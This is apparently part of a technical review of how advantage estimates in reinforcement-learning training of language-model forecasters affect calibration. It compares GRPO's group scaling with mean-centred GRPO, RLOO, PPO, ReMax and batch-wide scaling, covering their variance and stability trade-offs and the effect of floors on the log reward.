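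Later papers present the division as standard, including *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the RLCR reward, its calibration error fell, but its confidence didn't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They trace this to the confidences that models state before training. Three models put fewer than 5 percent of theirs below 0.5, and a model seldom learns about values that it seldom states. That argument holds with or without the division. This shortage of low confidences and the effect of unanimous groups could reinforce each other, because a model that states only high confidences has little to counter an upward push.

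*SAVOR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, also uses a Brier penalty and keeps the division. It adds a bonus based on the calibration error of the whole group, so a rollout's reward depends on the others. With that reward, mean-centred GRPO alone would not guarantee truthful confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a different kind of label. They train confidence partly on the share of the group's answers that are right, which is a steadier estimate of $h$ than one rollout's success or failure. Such a label would also soften the effect of group scaling. If all the rollouts share a label $t$ and the reward is $-(p-t)^2$, scaling a tight bunch of confidences keeps only the direction towards $t$. The confidences then settle at the median of the labels instead of their average. The median of a label that is 1 seven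 times out of ten is 1, but the median share of right answers in groups of eight is 0.75 when $h$ is 0.7. (If every group is unanimous, the labels are 0 and 1 again and the benefit is gone.)

### A test for other rewards

Group scaling is safe for a new task if, for each question, the group's rewards would have the same standard deviation under every outcome that is possible given what the model sees. The division then only changes the question's weight. Otherwise, it favours the outcomes with the smaller standard deviation, and the best response can change.

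The test assumes that each rollout's reward depends only on its own answer and the outcome. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a bonus for varied answers broke this assumption, and group scaling moved the final mix of answers by up to 0.19, although the task had no uncertain outcome.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the division doesn't automatically leave the goal of training intact. Suppose a multiple-choice test has an unreliable answer key. Among questions that look alike, the key lists A for 40 percent, B for 35 percent and C for 25 percent, and the model currently answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In a large group, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 if the key lists A and 0.3 if it lists B or C.

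| Answer | Share of questions where the key agrees | Average advantage, mean-centred GRPO | Average advantage with group scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.35 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.17 |

Group scaling makes B more likely, although A is right more often. With only two options this wouldn't happen, because a group with $k$ right answers out of $G$ has the same standard deviation as one with $G-k$.

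## Which ways of computing the advantage keep truthful reporting optimal?

A single division causes the distortion, so the simplest fix is to skip that division. Several older methods only subtract a baseline from the reward. They differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and how much computation it needs. A training program can also keep a divisor, as long as it is the same for both outcomes.

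### Mean-centred GRPO

Without the division, the advantage is

$$A_i=r_i-\bar r.$$

This needs at least two rollouts per question and no computation beyond what GRPO already does. The expected update is $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the expected score, so the truthful report stays optimal at any group size.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the change in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes two divisions from GRPO. The first is group scaling, which they blame for the difficulty bias described earlier. The second is the division by answer length. For a given advantage, this division gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, and the model drifts towards writing more when it is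 wrong.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this experiment provides no evidence about calibration.

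For forecasts, only the removal of group scaling affects which probability is optimal to report. A rollout's length is fixed before it is scored, so dividing by length shrinks the update by the same factor whether or not the event happens. The two outcomes keep their correct weights, and among rollouts of equal length the truthful report still does best. Averaging over tokens can still teach a forecaster to ramble. Turtel and colleagues kept this averaging in their mean-centred GRPO.

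Mean-centred GRPO has since become a common choice for training forecasting models. Ye and colleagues used it for their main models. The best of these lowered the Brier score on their test events from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 percent. They report that OpenForecaster (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) was also trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

Ye and colleagues also retrained their own starting model with OpenForecaster's recipe, on 52,183 questions generated from news articles, in groups of eight and without group scaling. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They suspect that the recipe, which supplies a fixed set of passages with each question, leaves the model poorly prepared to search for evidence itself, which would limit the benefit of an undistorted target. The model made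 8.3 tool calls per forecast after training, compared with 12.4 before.

Ye and colleagues' proof for centring assumes shared evidence, but it extends easily to rollouts that run their own searches. Given the outcome and the news archive, each rollout's searches, reasoning and report are independent of the other rollouts, which is all the proof requires. The proof also holds with a penalty for badly formatted answers, because each rollout's penalty depends only on its own answer.

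### Leaving out the rollout's own reward

Kool, van Hoof and Welling described RLOO, the leave-one-out method, in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. Its advantage is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j .$$

The sum of the other rewards is $G\bar r-r_i$, so

$$A_i=\frac{(G-1)r_i-G\bar r+r_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The RLOO advantage is the mean-centred advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, as Liu and colleagues and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) point out. The factor cancels the $(G-1)/G$ that mean-centring introduces. In the running example, the report of 0.9 scores −0.01 if the event happens and the other three average −0.097, so its RLOO advantage is +0.087. Mean-centring gives +0.065, and multiplying that by 4/3 gives the same +0.087.

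The factor between RLOO and mean-centred GRPO advantages is the same for every rollout and both outcomes. With the Adam optimizer, it has almost no effect on step size either, because Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients, which cancels a constant factor. The factor matters only when training includes terms that don't scale with it, such as a penalty for drifting from the reference model or a cap on the size of the gradient. The choice between the two methods therefore depends largely on which one the training code offers.

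### A prediction made before the outcome

PPO's second network, $V_\psi$, reads the question and the answer so far and predicts the final reward. For the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$ the advantage is

$$A_{i,t}=r_i-V_\psi(s_{i,t}),$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the text before that token. The zero-sum identity applies here to each token, given the text before it. The prediction is already fixed when the model draws the token, so subtracting it cannot favour any token.

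A badly trained network doesn't change this. If it predicted −0.5 everywhere in the running example, instead of the accurate −0.225, every advantage would be 0.275 higher. The four reports would therefore keep their order, and 0.7 would still have the highest average advantage.

In Bereket and Leskovec's toy experiment, PPO's second network is a table with one number per category. Each number settles near the average reward of the model's reports in that category, taken over both outcomes. The network's prediction doesn't depend on how a particular question resolves, so subtracting it leaves the luck of the outcome in the advantage, while subtracting a group average removes it. But PPO can give more credit to a token that introduces a useful consideration than to the filler around it, which mean-centred GRPO and RLOO cannot.

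Most PPO programs compute the advantage by generalized advantage estimation, which has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. PPO keeps truthful reporting optimal only at $\lambda=1$, where the estimate reduces to the formula above. Bereket and Leskovec's analysis uses this unbiased version. At lower values, the value network's later predictions partly replace the actual reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, a common setting, the actual reward has a weight of 0.77 in the advantage of a token five positions before the end, and less than 0.01 for a token a hundred positions before the end. The network's errors then affect the target. If it overestimates the reward for confidently argued answers, the update will reward such arguments even when the outcomes don't support them.

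### One greedy answer

ReMax needs neither a group nor a second network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *ReMax* for training on human feedback. The name combines REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with the mathematical operation argmax. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, the model writes one additional answer in which it always takes the most likely next token, and the baseline is that answer's reward. For a forecast, let $p^\ast$ be the probability in this greedy answer. The advantage of a sampled rollout is

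$$A_i=S(p_i,y)-S(p^\ast,y).$$

The program scores both answers on the same outcome. To see that the baseline adds no bias, hold the outcome fixed. The greedy answer involves no random draws, so $S(p^\ast,y)$ is then a single number $b_y$, whichever answers the model happens to sample. Since the average of $u_i$ is zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(r_i-b_y)\mid y\big]=g_y-b_y\,\mathbb{E}[u_i]=g_y .$$

Averaging over the outcomes gives $q\,g_1+(1-q)\,g_0$, the gradient of the expected score, without the factor $(G-1)/G$. One sampled rollout and one greedy rollout per question are enough.

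The table compares the baselines on the four reports at $q=0.7$, with each number averaged over the two outcomes. The PPO column assumes that the network predicts −0.225, and the ReMax column assumes that the greedy answer is 0.7.

| Report | Mean-centred GRPO | RLOO | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | +0.007 | +0.005 | −0.010 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | +0.020 | +0.015 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.007 | +0.005 | −0.010 |
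| 0.9 | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.025 | −0.040 |

Under ReMax, the truthful report has an average advantage of zero because it is the greedy answer. Its probability still rises, since the update makes the other three less likely. If the greedy answer were 0.9, every number in the ReMax column would be 0.04 higher and the order would be the same. A poor greedy answer is a less useful point of comparison, but it doesn't change which report is optimal.

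### Two methods called ReMax

Turtel and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the method they call ReMax, but they describe a different one. They use a "learned" baseline $b_i$ for each sampled answer, trained with its own learning rate to predict rewards by minimizing the squared error. Their method doesn't use a greedy answer and is closer to PPO's value network than to ReMax as Li and colleagues define it.

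The greedy baseline depends on the outcome, because the program scores the greedy answer after the event. A learned baseline has to be a prediction made without the outcome, unless the outcome is one of its inputs. The greedy baseline requires generating one more answer per question, while the learned one requires training a predictor. The good results of Turtel and colleagues' ReMax model on prediction-market questions are evidence for a learned baseline without group scaling, but they don't show how well a greedy baseline would have worked.

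A learned baseline also has to predict the score without using the report. If the network's input included the finished answer, with the probability at the end, it would learn the expected score of each report, which is −0.21 for 0.7 and −0.25 for 0.9 in the running example. Subtracting these would leave every report with an average advantage of zero, so there would be no training signal. Turtel and colleagues' model did improve, which suggests that their baseline doesn't fully account for the report's effect on the expected score.

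### Dividing by the same number for both outcomes

The division was meant to keep advantages at a steady size, and some practitioners will still want that. Truthful reporting stays optimal if the program divides by the same number for both outcomes, because the factor in the odds formula that shifts the target is then 1. The designs below are derived from this formula, not taken from a published training run.

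The simplest choice is a number fixed in advance, such as the average spread of the rewards over the last hundred batches, because the current outcome doesn't affect it.

A program can also compute a divisor for each group. Because it has the whole scoring rule, it can calculate what each report would have earned under the outcome that didn't occur, using a few arithmetic operations and no call to the model. In the running example, the spreads under the two outcomes are 0.057 and 0.168. The program divides by their unweighted average, 0.112, whichever way the event turned out.

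| Report | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at $q=0.7$ | Average with group scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.76 | +1.91 | +0.04 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.13 | +0.76 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.31 | −0.58 | +0.04 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.58 | −2.09 | −0.22 | +0.38 |

The truthful report again ranks first. The penalty for reporting 0.9 when the event does not happen also stays large, at −2.09, whereas group scaling reduces it to −1.40.

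The two score spreads don't need equal weights, but weights that depend on the actual outcome bring the distortion back. The program could weight the spreads by the group's average report $m$, or use the spread $s$ of the reports themselves, which doesn't involve the outcome. With the Brier reward and tightly bunched reports, the two score spreads are $2(1-m)s$ and $2ms$, and their plain average is exactly $s$. For a question with five possible answers, the program would compute five spreads and average them.

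Within any group, the reports now rank by their true expected scores, because averaging over the outcome leaves the group's centred expected scores divided by one positive number. But the divisor still depends on the rollout's own report, so in a small group a rollout can raise its advantage by reporting a value close to the others, which keeps the spread small. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, three rollouts report 0.8 and the program divides by the spread of the reports. A fourth rollout has an average advantage of +0.17 if it reports 0.7, but +0.33 if it reports 0.79. The update still moves the reports down, and once the others are at 0.7, any other report has a negative average advantage. Training would therefore move toward the truth, but it might do so in smaller steps.

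Leaving the rollout out of its own divisor removes the catch. Let $d_{-i}$ be the divisor computed from the other $G-1$ reports, and combine it with the RLOO baseline. The other rollouts are independent of rollout $i$, and $d_{-i}$ is independent of the outcome, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{d_{-i}}\Big]\;\big[q\,g_1+(1-q)\,g_0\big].$$

This is the right direction at every group size of three or more. The divisor needs a lower limit because it would be zero if the other reports were all identical. Questions on which the model's reports are close together would still get more weight, which is the forecasting version of the difficulty bias, but the model would be learning the right probability on each question.

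### Scaling over the whole batch

Liu and colleagues note that dividing advantages by a standard deviation is common in reinforcement learning, but that implementations typically compute it over the entire batch rather than separately for each question. Many PPO implementations do this, as does REINFORCE++, a 2025 method for language models. Because the batch contains many questions with different outcomes, any one outcome has little influence on the divisor.

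The running example gives an estimate of the remaining distortion. Suppose every group in a batch contains the same four reports, every event has a probability of 0.7, and the program subtracts each group's average first. The variance of a group's rewards is 0.0032 if its event happens and 0.0282 if it doesn't. The batch variance is the average of the groups' variances, so changing one group's outcome changes it by 0.025 divided by the number of groups. The targets below assume that the other groups have average variance.

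| Groups in the batch | Factor on the odds | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (group scaling) | 2.96 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 0.70 |

Ye and colleagues sample 128 groups per round, so batch-wide scaling would have moved the target by only about 0.002.

The calculation assumes that the outcomes in a batch are independent. If half the questions were about the same election, they would resolve together, and the divisor would depend heavily on that one result. This can happen in forecasting, especially when the training data includes the same event on several dates. Shuffling events across batches mostly prevents it.

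Two other common methods, Adam and gradient clipping, also rescale whole batches. Adam's running average includes the current gradient with a weight of only 5 percent in Ye and colleagues' settings and 0.1 percent in Turtel and colleagues', so a surprising outcome barely affects its own step size. Gradient clipping is a bigger concern. Turtel and colleagues shorten any gradient longer than 1. Surprising outcomes tend to produce the longest gradients, so clipping would reduce their weight much as group scaling does. How much this matters depends on how often gradients exceed the limit and how many questions contribute to each step.

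### Training without an advantage

A model that outputs its probability directly doesn't need any of these methods. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a small network to route court documents to the right office. The network returns a probability $p_a$ for each option $a$ instead of writing text. Those probabilities are a smooth function of its parameters, so the scoring rule can be differentiated with respect to the parameters.

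They also show how this relates to reinforcement learning. Suppose the model instead sampled one option from its probabilities and received the reward $r_a=c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not. The model draws option $a$ with probability $p_a$, and $p_a$ times the gradient of its logarithm is simply the gradient of $p_a$. The expected policy gradient is therefore

$$\sum_a r_a\,\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2,$$

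which is half the gradient of the (negative) Brier score. Both methods have the same optimum, but differentiating directly avoids the noise from sampling. Antunes and colleagues reserve reinforcement learning for cases in which only the result of the chosen action is visible. If an office receives a document by mistake, for example, the mistake doesn't reveal which office should have had it.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also stop truthful reporting from being optimal in the sampled version. With two options and a probability $p$ for the first, the sampled rewards have a standard deviation of $2(1-p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if the first option is right and $2p\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if it is wrong. The second is $p/(1-p)$ times the first, which is the same factor that skews the target when a language model's reports cluster around $p$.

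Direct training only partly works for a forecaster that reasons in text. The score is differentiable with respect to the probabilities of the final number, but the reasoning before it consists of sampled tokens, and improving those still requires an advantage.

Bereket and Leskovec mention another framing, in which the target is an estimate of the outcome's probability instead of the outcome itself. If $t$ is the estimate and the reward is $-(p-t)^2$, the reward for reporting $p$ doesn't depend on the outcome. The rewards in a given group then have only one possible spread, so scaling by it can't favour one outcome over another. Bereket and Leskovec point out that this requires reliable estimates before training starts, and that a model trained on them has less opportunity to learn to make sharper ones.

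### What the training libraries do

Most researchers compute the advantage with a library such as TRL or verl, which Bereket and Leskovec used to train their language models. In versions from 2025, both libraries apply group scaling by default for GRPO. Setting `scale_rewards` in TRL or `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` in verl to false gives mean-centred GRPO. Names and defaults change between releases, so they need checking against the installed version.

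In verl, a separate option, `algorithm.adv_estimator`, selects the estimator. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, prints commands that set it to `remax` to run ReMax as a comparison. Switching from GRPO to RLOO or ReMax this way removes group scaling, although verl may still scale advantages over the whole batch.

Turning off group scaling doesn't turn off averaging over tokens, which divides the loss by the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source PPO implementations in March 2025, including TRL and verl, and all five did this.

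You can check whether group scaling is active, without relying on the documentation, by computing the standard deviation of the advantages in each group. If scaling is active, the standard deviation is about 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. Otherwise it varies from group to group, and for reports well above one half it is larger on questions that resolved no.

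## What does dropping the division cost in variance and stability?

GRPO divides advantages by the group's spread so that every question produces an update of about the same size. A forecaster trained without the division might therefore learn more slowly or less steadily. The most developed argument for the division comes from mathematics training, where *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing sets a suitable step size for each question.

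### A step size for each question

The gradient gives the direction to move the parameters, but the safe step size depends on the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step overshoots where the curvature is high, so a common rule is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward on a question is the success rate $h$. If $h$ follows an S-shaped logistic curve as a parameter changes, its slope is $h(1-h)$ and its curvature is never larger than that, so the curve is nearly flat when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. The variance of the reward is also $h(1-h)$, so the rewards alone give an upper limit on the curvature.

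Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is linear in the parameters, apart from a normalizing term. They also show that the curvature stays below a constant times the standard deviation along a short enough step, which is why they divide by the standard deviation and not by the variance.

Their main theorem limits how slowly the gradient shrinks towards zero during training. The division multiplies this limit by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards, so it improves the guarantee when that average is below 0.4. For a single question, the standard deviation is below 0.4 when the success rate is below 20 or above 80 percent. The limits with and without the division are both upper bounds, so a smaller one suggests but doesn't prove that GRPO is faster.

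The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer and that training uses exact gradients. It also assumes that the gradients of different questions are at right angles to each other, so that training on one question leaves the others unchanged. Ge and colleagues measured these angles in a real model and found that they were nearly right angles at the start of training and less so by the end.

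The abstract of the earlier conference version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports faster and more stable learning with normalization on synthetic tasks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The 2026 version gives figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. All methods subtract the group's average and use the learning rate that worked best without the division.

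| Final accuracy (percent) | GSM8K, easier questions | GSM8K, harder questions | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group scaling | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| One divisor for the whole batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The standard deviation between runs is 0.4 to 1.5 points, so group scaling has a modest but consistent lead. Using a single divisor for the whole batch gives between a third and a half of the gain and barely changes the target for forecasts.

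Group scaling did not always beat no division with a 7-billion-parameter model. In a single run on harder problems, it finished about 6 points ahead on a separate competition test. In three runs on a mixed set, of which the model could already solve 68 percent, the two methods tied at 85.9 and 86.1 percent. Ge and colleagues explain that groups of eight limit the division's effect. Among groups with both right and wrong answers, it can change one question's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.5.

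Forecasting has no such ceiling. In the running example, the division weights one outcome 2.96 times as heavily as the other, and for reports bunched around 0.95, the factor is about 19.

### Questions that pull against each other

Part of the curvature argument carries over to forecasts. The derivation here is not from the paper, but it uses the same simplified model. Let $x$ be the vector of features that describes an answer and $\bar x$ its average over the model's answers. If the outcome is $y$, the curvature of the model's average score is

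$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S(p,y)-\mu_y)\,(x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^{\top}\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this matrix is at most $K\sigma_y$, where the constant $K$ depends on the features but not on the outcome. The score spread therefore limits the curvature separately for each outcome. Dividing by $\sigma_1$ would be a reasonable way to choose a step size if every question resolved yes.

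The assumption that the gradients are at right angles does not hold here. On questions the model can't tell apart, the updates from yes and no outcomes, $g_1$ and $g_0$, cancel at the truthful report. They therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and giving each its own step size moves the report away from the truthful one.

For a forecast, the relevant curvature is that of the expected score, which is at most $K(q\sigma_1+(1-q)\sigma_0)$. This bound doesn't depend on how a particular question resolved, and it is at most $2K$ times the plain average of the two spreads. The curvature argument therefore supports the divisor described earlier that averages the spreads under both outcomes, and it gives no reason to use only the spread under the outcome that occurred.

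Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that doesn't need the assumption. It samples each question with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides by that standard deviation, so the two effects cancel on average. It scored 87.1 percent on the mixed set, slightly ahead of the other methods.

The same cancellation would work for forecasts if the program drew questions in proportion to their spread under the outcome that occurred. In the running example, it would draw questions that resolved no 2.96 times as often as questions that resolved yes. But it would have to estimate the spreads from earlier rollouts on the same questions, and Turtel's group found that a model soon memorizes outcomes when it sees questions twice.

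### How many questions it takes

Dropping the division makes the signal smaller, but the size of the signal matters less than its size relative to the noise. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, nearly all reports are 0.6, and one rollout reports 0.65. With the Brier reward, that rollout scores 0.0375 better than the others if the event happens and 0.0625 worse if it doesn't. Its average advantage is

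$$0.7\times0.0375-0.3\times0.0625=0.0075,$$

and the standard deviation over the two outcomes is $0.1\times\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}\approx0.046$. The noise on one question is six times the signal. Averaging over $n$ similar questions divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so the signal equals one standard error after $(0.046/0.0075)^2\approx37$ questions. Reaching two standard errors takes four times as many.

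For two reports that are very close together around $m$, the number of questions for one standard error is

$$n=\frac{q(1-q)}{(q-m)^2}.$$

A statistician would also need this many outcomes to tell a rate of $q$ from a rate of $m$ with the same confidence. Most of the noise in mean-centred GRPO therefore comes from the outcomes themselves, and no choice of advantage can get more information about $q$ out of them.

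In a scaled group of two, the higher report's advantage has an average of 0.4, as calculated earlier, and a standard deviation of 0.92. The average is therefore one standard error from zero after only about five questions. This number is $q(1-q)/(q-\tfrac12)^2$, the formula above with one half in place of $m$. The scaled pair gives a clearer signal because it tests only whether the event is more likely than not, which is easier to determine.

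| Reports close to | Mean-centred: questions for one standard error | Mean-centred: direction | Scaled pair: questions for one standard error | Scaled pair: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21 | up | 5 | up |
| 0.68 | 525 | up | 5 | up |
| 0.70 | no signal | none | 5 | up |
| 0.90 | 5 | down | 5 | up |

The scaled pair is quicker both below and above 0.7, but above 0.7 it moves the report in the wrong direction. Mean-centred GRPO slows down as the reports approach the truth, since it is hard to tell 0.68 from 0.70 using outcomes. The toy experiment by Bereket and Leskovec had about 500 questions per category, close to the 525 in the table. Real forecasting questions are all different, so the model has to average across questions that it treats as similar, and a low learning rate helps it do so. Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both trained their mean-centred models with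 a learning rate of one millionth.

### How much luck the baseline removes

A poor baseline adds noise on top of this. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and all the reports are close to it. A value network that predicts the reward before the outcome is known learns to predict the expected reward, −0.21. The actual reward is about −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so every rollout in the group gets an advantage of about +0.12 or −0.28. The standard deviation of this advantage is about 0.18, more than 70 times the 0.0025 gain in expected reward from reporting 0.7 instead of 0.65.

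This noise averages out over many questions, but its effect on a single group's update shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. Subtracting the group mean removes the noise completely.

A greedy answer scored on the same outcome does nearly as well if it is close to the other reports. If the reports lie around $m$ and the greedy answer is $p^\ast$, the luck left in the advantages has a standard deviation of

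$$2\,|m-p^\ast|\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

For the value network, the corresponding figure is $|2m-1|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the same as for a greedy answer of one half. A greedy answer is therefore the better baseline when it is closer than one half to the typical report. With reports around 0.7, a greedy answer of 0.8 leaves noise of 0.09, and one of 0.7 leaves none.

A single answer may be unrepresentative, though, and averaging several reduces that error. If the reports have a standard deviation of 0.05, using one answer as the baseline leaves noise of about 0.05. Using the average of three other rollouts, as RLOO does with groups of four, leaves about 0.03.

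ReMax also has to generate the greedy answer, which it doesn't train on. This doubles the text generated with one sampled rollout per question, and adds 25 percent with four rollouts and 6 percent with 16. With a budget of two answers per question, RLOO trains on both and ReMax on only one. If the forecaster searches for evidence, the greedy answer also requires an extra set of searches.

The noise from a baseline predicted in advance doesn't seem to prevent effective training, since Turtel and colleagues' best model after 10,000 questions used one, though with a higher learning rate.

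### Unusable answers and gibberish

Without the division, each group's weight in the update is proportional to the spread of its scores. If the reports on one question are five times closer together than those on another, their Brier advantages are about five times smaller. The model therefore learns little from a question on which all the rollouts agree on a badly wrong probability. Dividing would give that question full weight, but it could easily push the reports further from the truth.

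Turtel and colleagues gave a training reward of −1, the worst possible Brier reward, to answers from which the program couldn't extract a probability. In testing, they used a milder −0.25, the score for answering one half. The table shows the mean-centred advantage of one unusable answer in a group of four whose other three reports are 0.7.

| Reward for an unusable answer | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at $q=0.7$ |
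|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.68 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| −0.25 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.03 |

The milder reward would have been a poor choice for training because the unusable answer would score higher than the truthful ones whenever the event didn't happen. The harsh reward discourages unusable answers under either outcome, but it produces very large advantages. If the reports in an ordinary group vary by 0.02 around 0.7, their typical advantages are 0.012 if the event happens and 0.028 if it doesn't. The unusable answer's advantage is 14 to 57 times as large, so a few such answers can determine the direction of an update.

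Group scaling would help stability by limiting the unusable answer's advantage to −1.73, less than twice the size of a typical scaled advantage. But it would also shrink the differences between the usable forecasts in that group almost to nothing.

Turtel and colleagues saw a different kind of instability when they trained with mean-centred GRPO and no safeguards. Some answers switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence, and others contained broken words or unfinished phrases. The reward depends only on the final number, so a garbled answer scores as well as a clear one with the same forecast. When a group contains an unusable answer, every usable answer in it also gets a positive advantage, however badly it is written.

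For their longer run on 110,000 questions, they added a separate scorer that checked each answer for out-of-place foreign text, nonsense and a missing explanation. The reward fell in proportion to the share of foreign or nonsensical text, and by a fixed amount if there was no explanation. A good explanation could earn a bonus. They also limited the length of answers and stopped training early if necessary. The gibberish became rarer but didn't disappear. In this run, 13.1 percent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent.

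Format penalties needn't change which probability is best to report. Ye and colleagues prove that theirs leave the best forecasting policy unchanged as long as some optimal forecaster passes every check. Their checks cover only whether the answer is valid, whether its probabilities add up to between 0.95 and 1.05, and whether the model called tools that exist. A bonus for good explanations is less safe, because if the scorer gives higher marks to confident explanations, the bonus rewards confidence regardless of the outcome.

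The evidence that dropping the division causes such failures is weak. Turtel and colleagues give examples of gibberish but don't report how often it occurs with and without the division, and they say that standard GRPO-style updates can also lead to gibberish and collapse. In Ye and colleagues' matched runs with the Brier reward, the model trained with the division gave more unusable answers.

Batch size may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Ye and colleagues computed each update from 1,024 rollouts, enough to limit the effect of a few extreme advantages. Turtel and colleagues describe two sequences on each of eight GPUs, which would make 16 rollouts per update if that was the whole batch.

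### What the optimizer absorbs

The Adam optimizer and its variant AdamW cancel constant factors in the gradient, so if dropping the division makes every gradient ten times smaller, they take about the same steps as before. Ge and colleagues make this point about their own runs, where only the relative weighting of the questions matters.

Adam also softens sudden jumps in gradient size. If a gradient is 50 times as large as the steady ones before it, the next step is only about three times the usual length with Turtel and colleagues' settings. It is about half the usual length with Ye and colleagues' settings, which let the running average adapt faster. Adam and gradient clipping both limit how far one bad batch can move the model, but they don't change the direction, so a few unusable answers that dominate a batch still dominate it after clipping.

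Dropping the division also causes a problem because it shrinks the advantages but not the other terms in the training objective. Turtel and colleagues' objective included a penalty for drifting from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.005, and a small bonus for varied text, both the same in the scaled and mean-centred runs. In the running example, scaling makes the advantages 6 to 18 times larger, so the penalty was relatively much weaker in the scaled run. Some of the difference in extreme forecasts between the two models may therefore come from the penalty holding the mean-centred model back more firmly. The reference was reset to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

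It can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues set both coefficients to zero and their models trained with group scaling still became overconfident. Anyone who turns off group scaling in existing code will probably need to retune these coefficients.

### The log reward and its floor

Turtel and colleagues argue that a bounded reward makes dropping the division less risky. A yes/no Brier reward lies between −1 and 0, so no single forecast can produce a very large advantage. The log reward has no lower limit, so a single confident mistake can dominate a batch.

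Suppose the true probability is 0.99, three rollouts report 0.9 and the fourth reports 0.999. The fourth is much closer to the truth and should gain on average under both rewards.

| Mean-centred advantage of the report of 0.999 | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | +0.0075 | +0.078 |
| Event does not happen | −0.14 | −3.45 |
| Average at $q=0.99$ | +0.006 | +0.043 |
| Questions for one standard error | 6 | 67 |

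The average has the right sign in both columns, but detecting it takes about 11 times as many questions with the log reward as with the Brier reward. With the log reward, a surprise that occurs once in a hundred questions produces an advantage 44 times as large as the usual one, compared with 19 times for the Brier reward.

To keep the log reward finite, Ye and colleagues set its probability floor at 0.001, which makes the worst reward −6.91. They prove that this floor breaks properness. Suppose an event has a true probability $\delta$ below 0.001. A truthful forecaster gets $\log(1-\delta)$ if the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who reports zero gets 0. If the event does happen, the floor gives both of them $\log 0.001$. The forecaster who reports zero is therefore ahead on average by

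$$-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)>0.$$

Reporting zero also scores better than reporting truthfully for probabilities somewhat above the floor. For an event with a probability of 0.002, a truthful report earns −0.0144 on average and a report of zero earns −0.0138. Truthful reporting scores better only above about 0.0027, which is $e$ times the floor (this calculation, for two outcomes, is not in the paper). The advantage of reporting zero is less than 0.001 in the log score and affects only very rare events. But a forecast of zero for something that happens once in 400 cases is a serious error for anyone who insures against it.

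A lower floor would narrow the affected range but allow larger penalties. With a floor of one in a million, reporting zero would be better only for events rarer than about 2.7 in a million, and the worst reward would be −13.8, twice as bad.

Bereket and Leskovec avoid the problem in another way, by limiting reports to whole percentages from 1 to 99. The model can't report zero, so the worst reward is −4.6. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the closest it can report is 1 percent, which is ten times too high. Ye and colleagues trained their main models with the Brier reward, which needs no floor. Their log-reward run without group scaling also produced very few unusable answers.

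## Does the division explain overconfidence in other models trained on outcomes?

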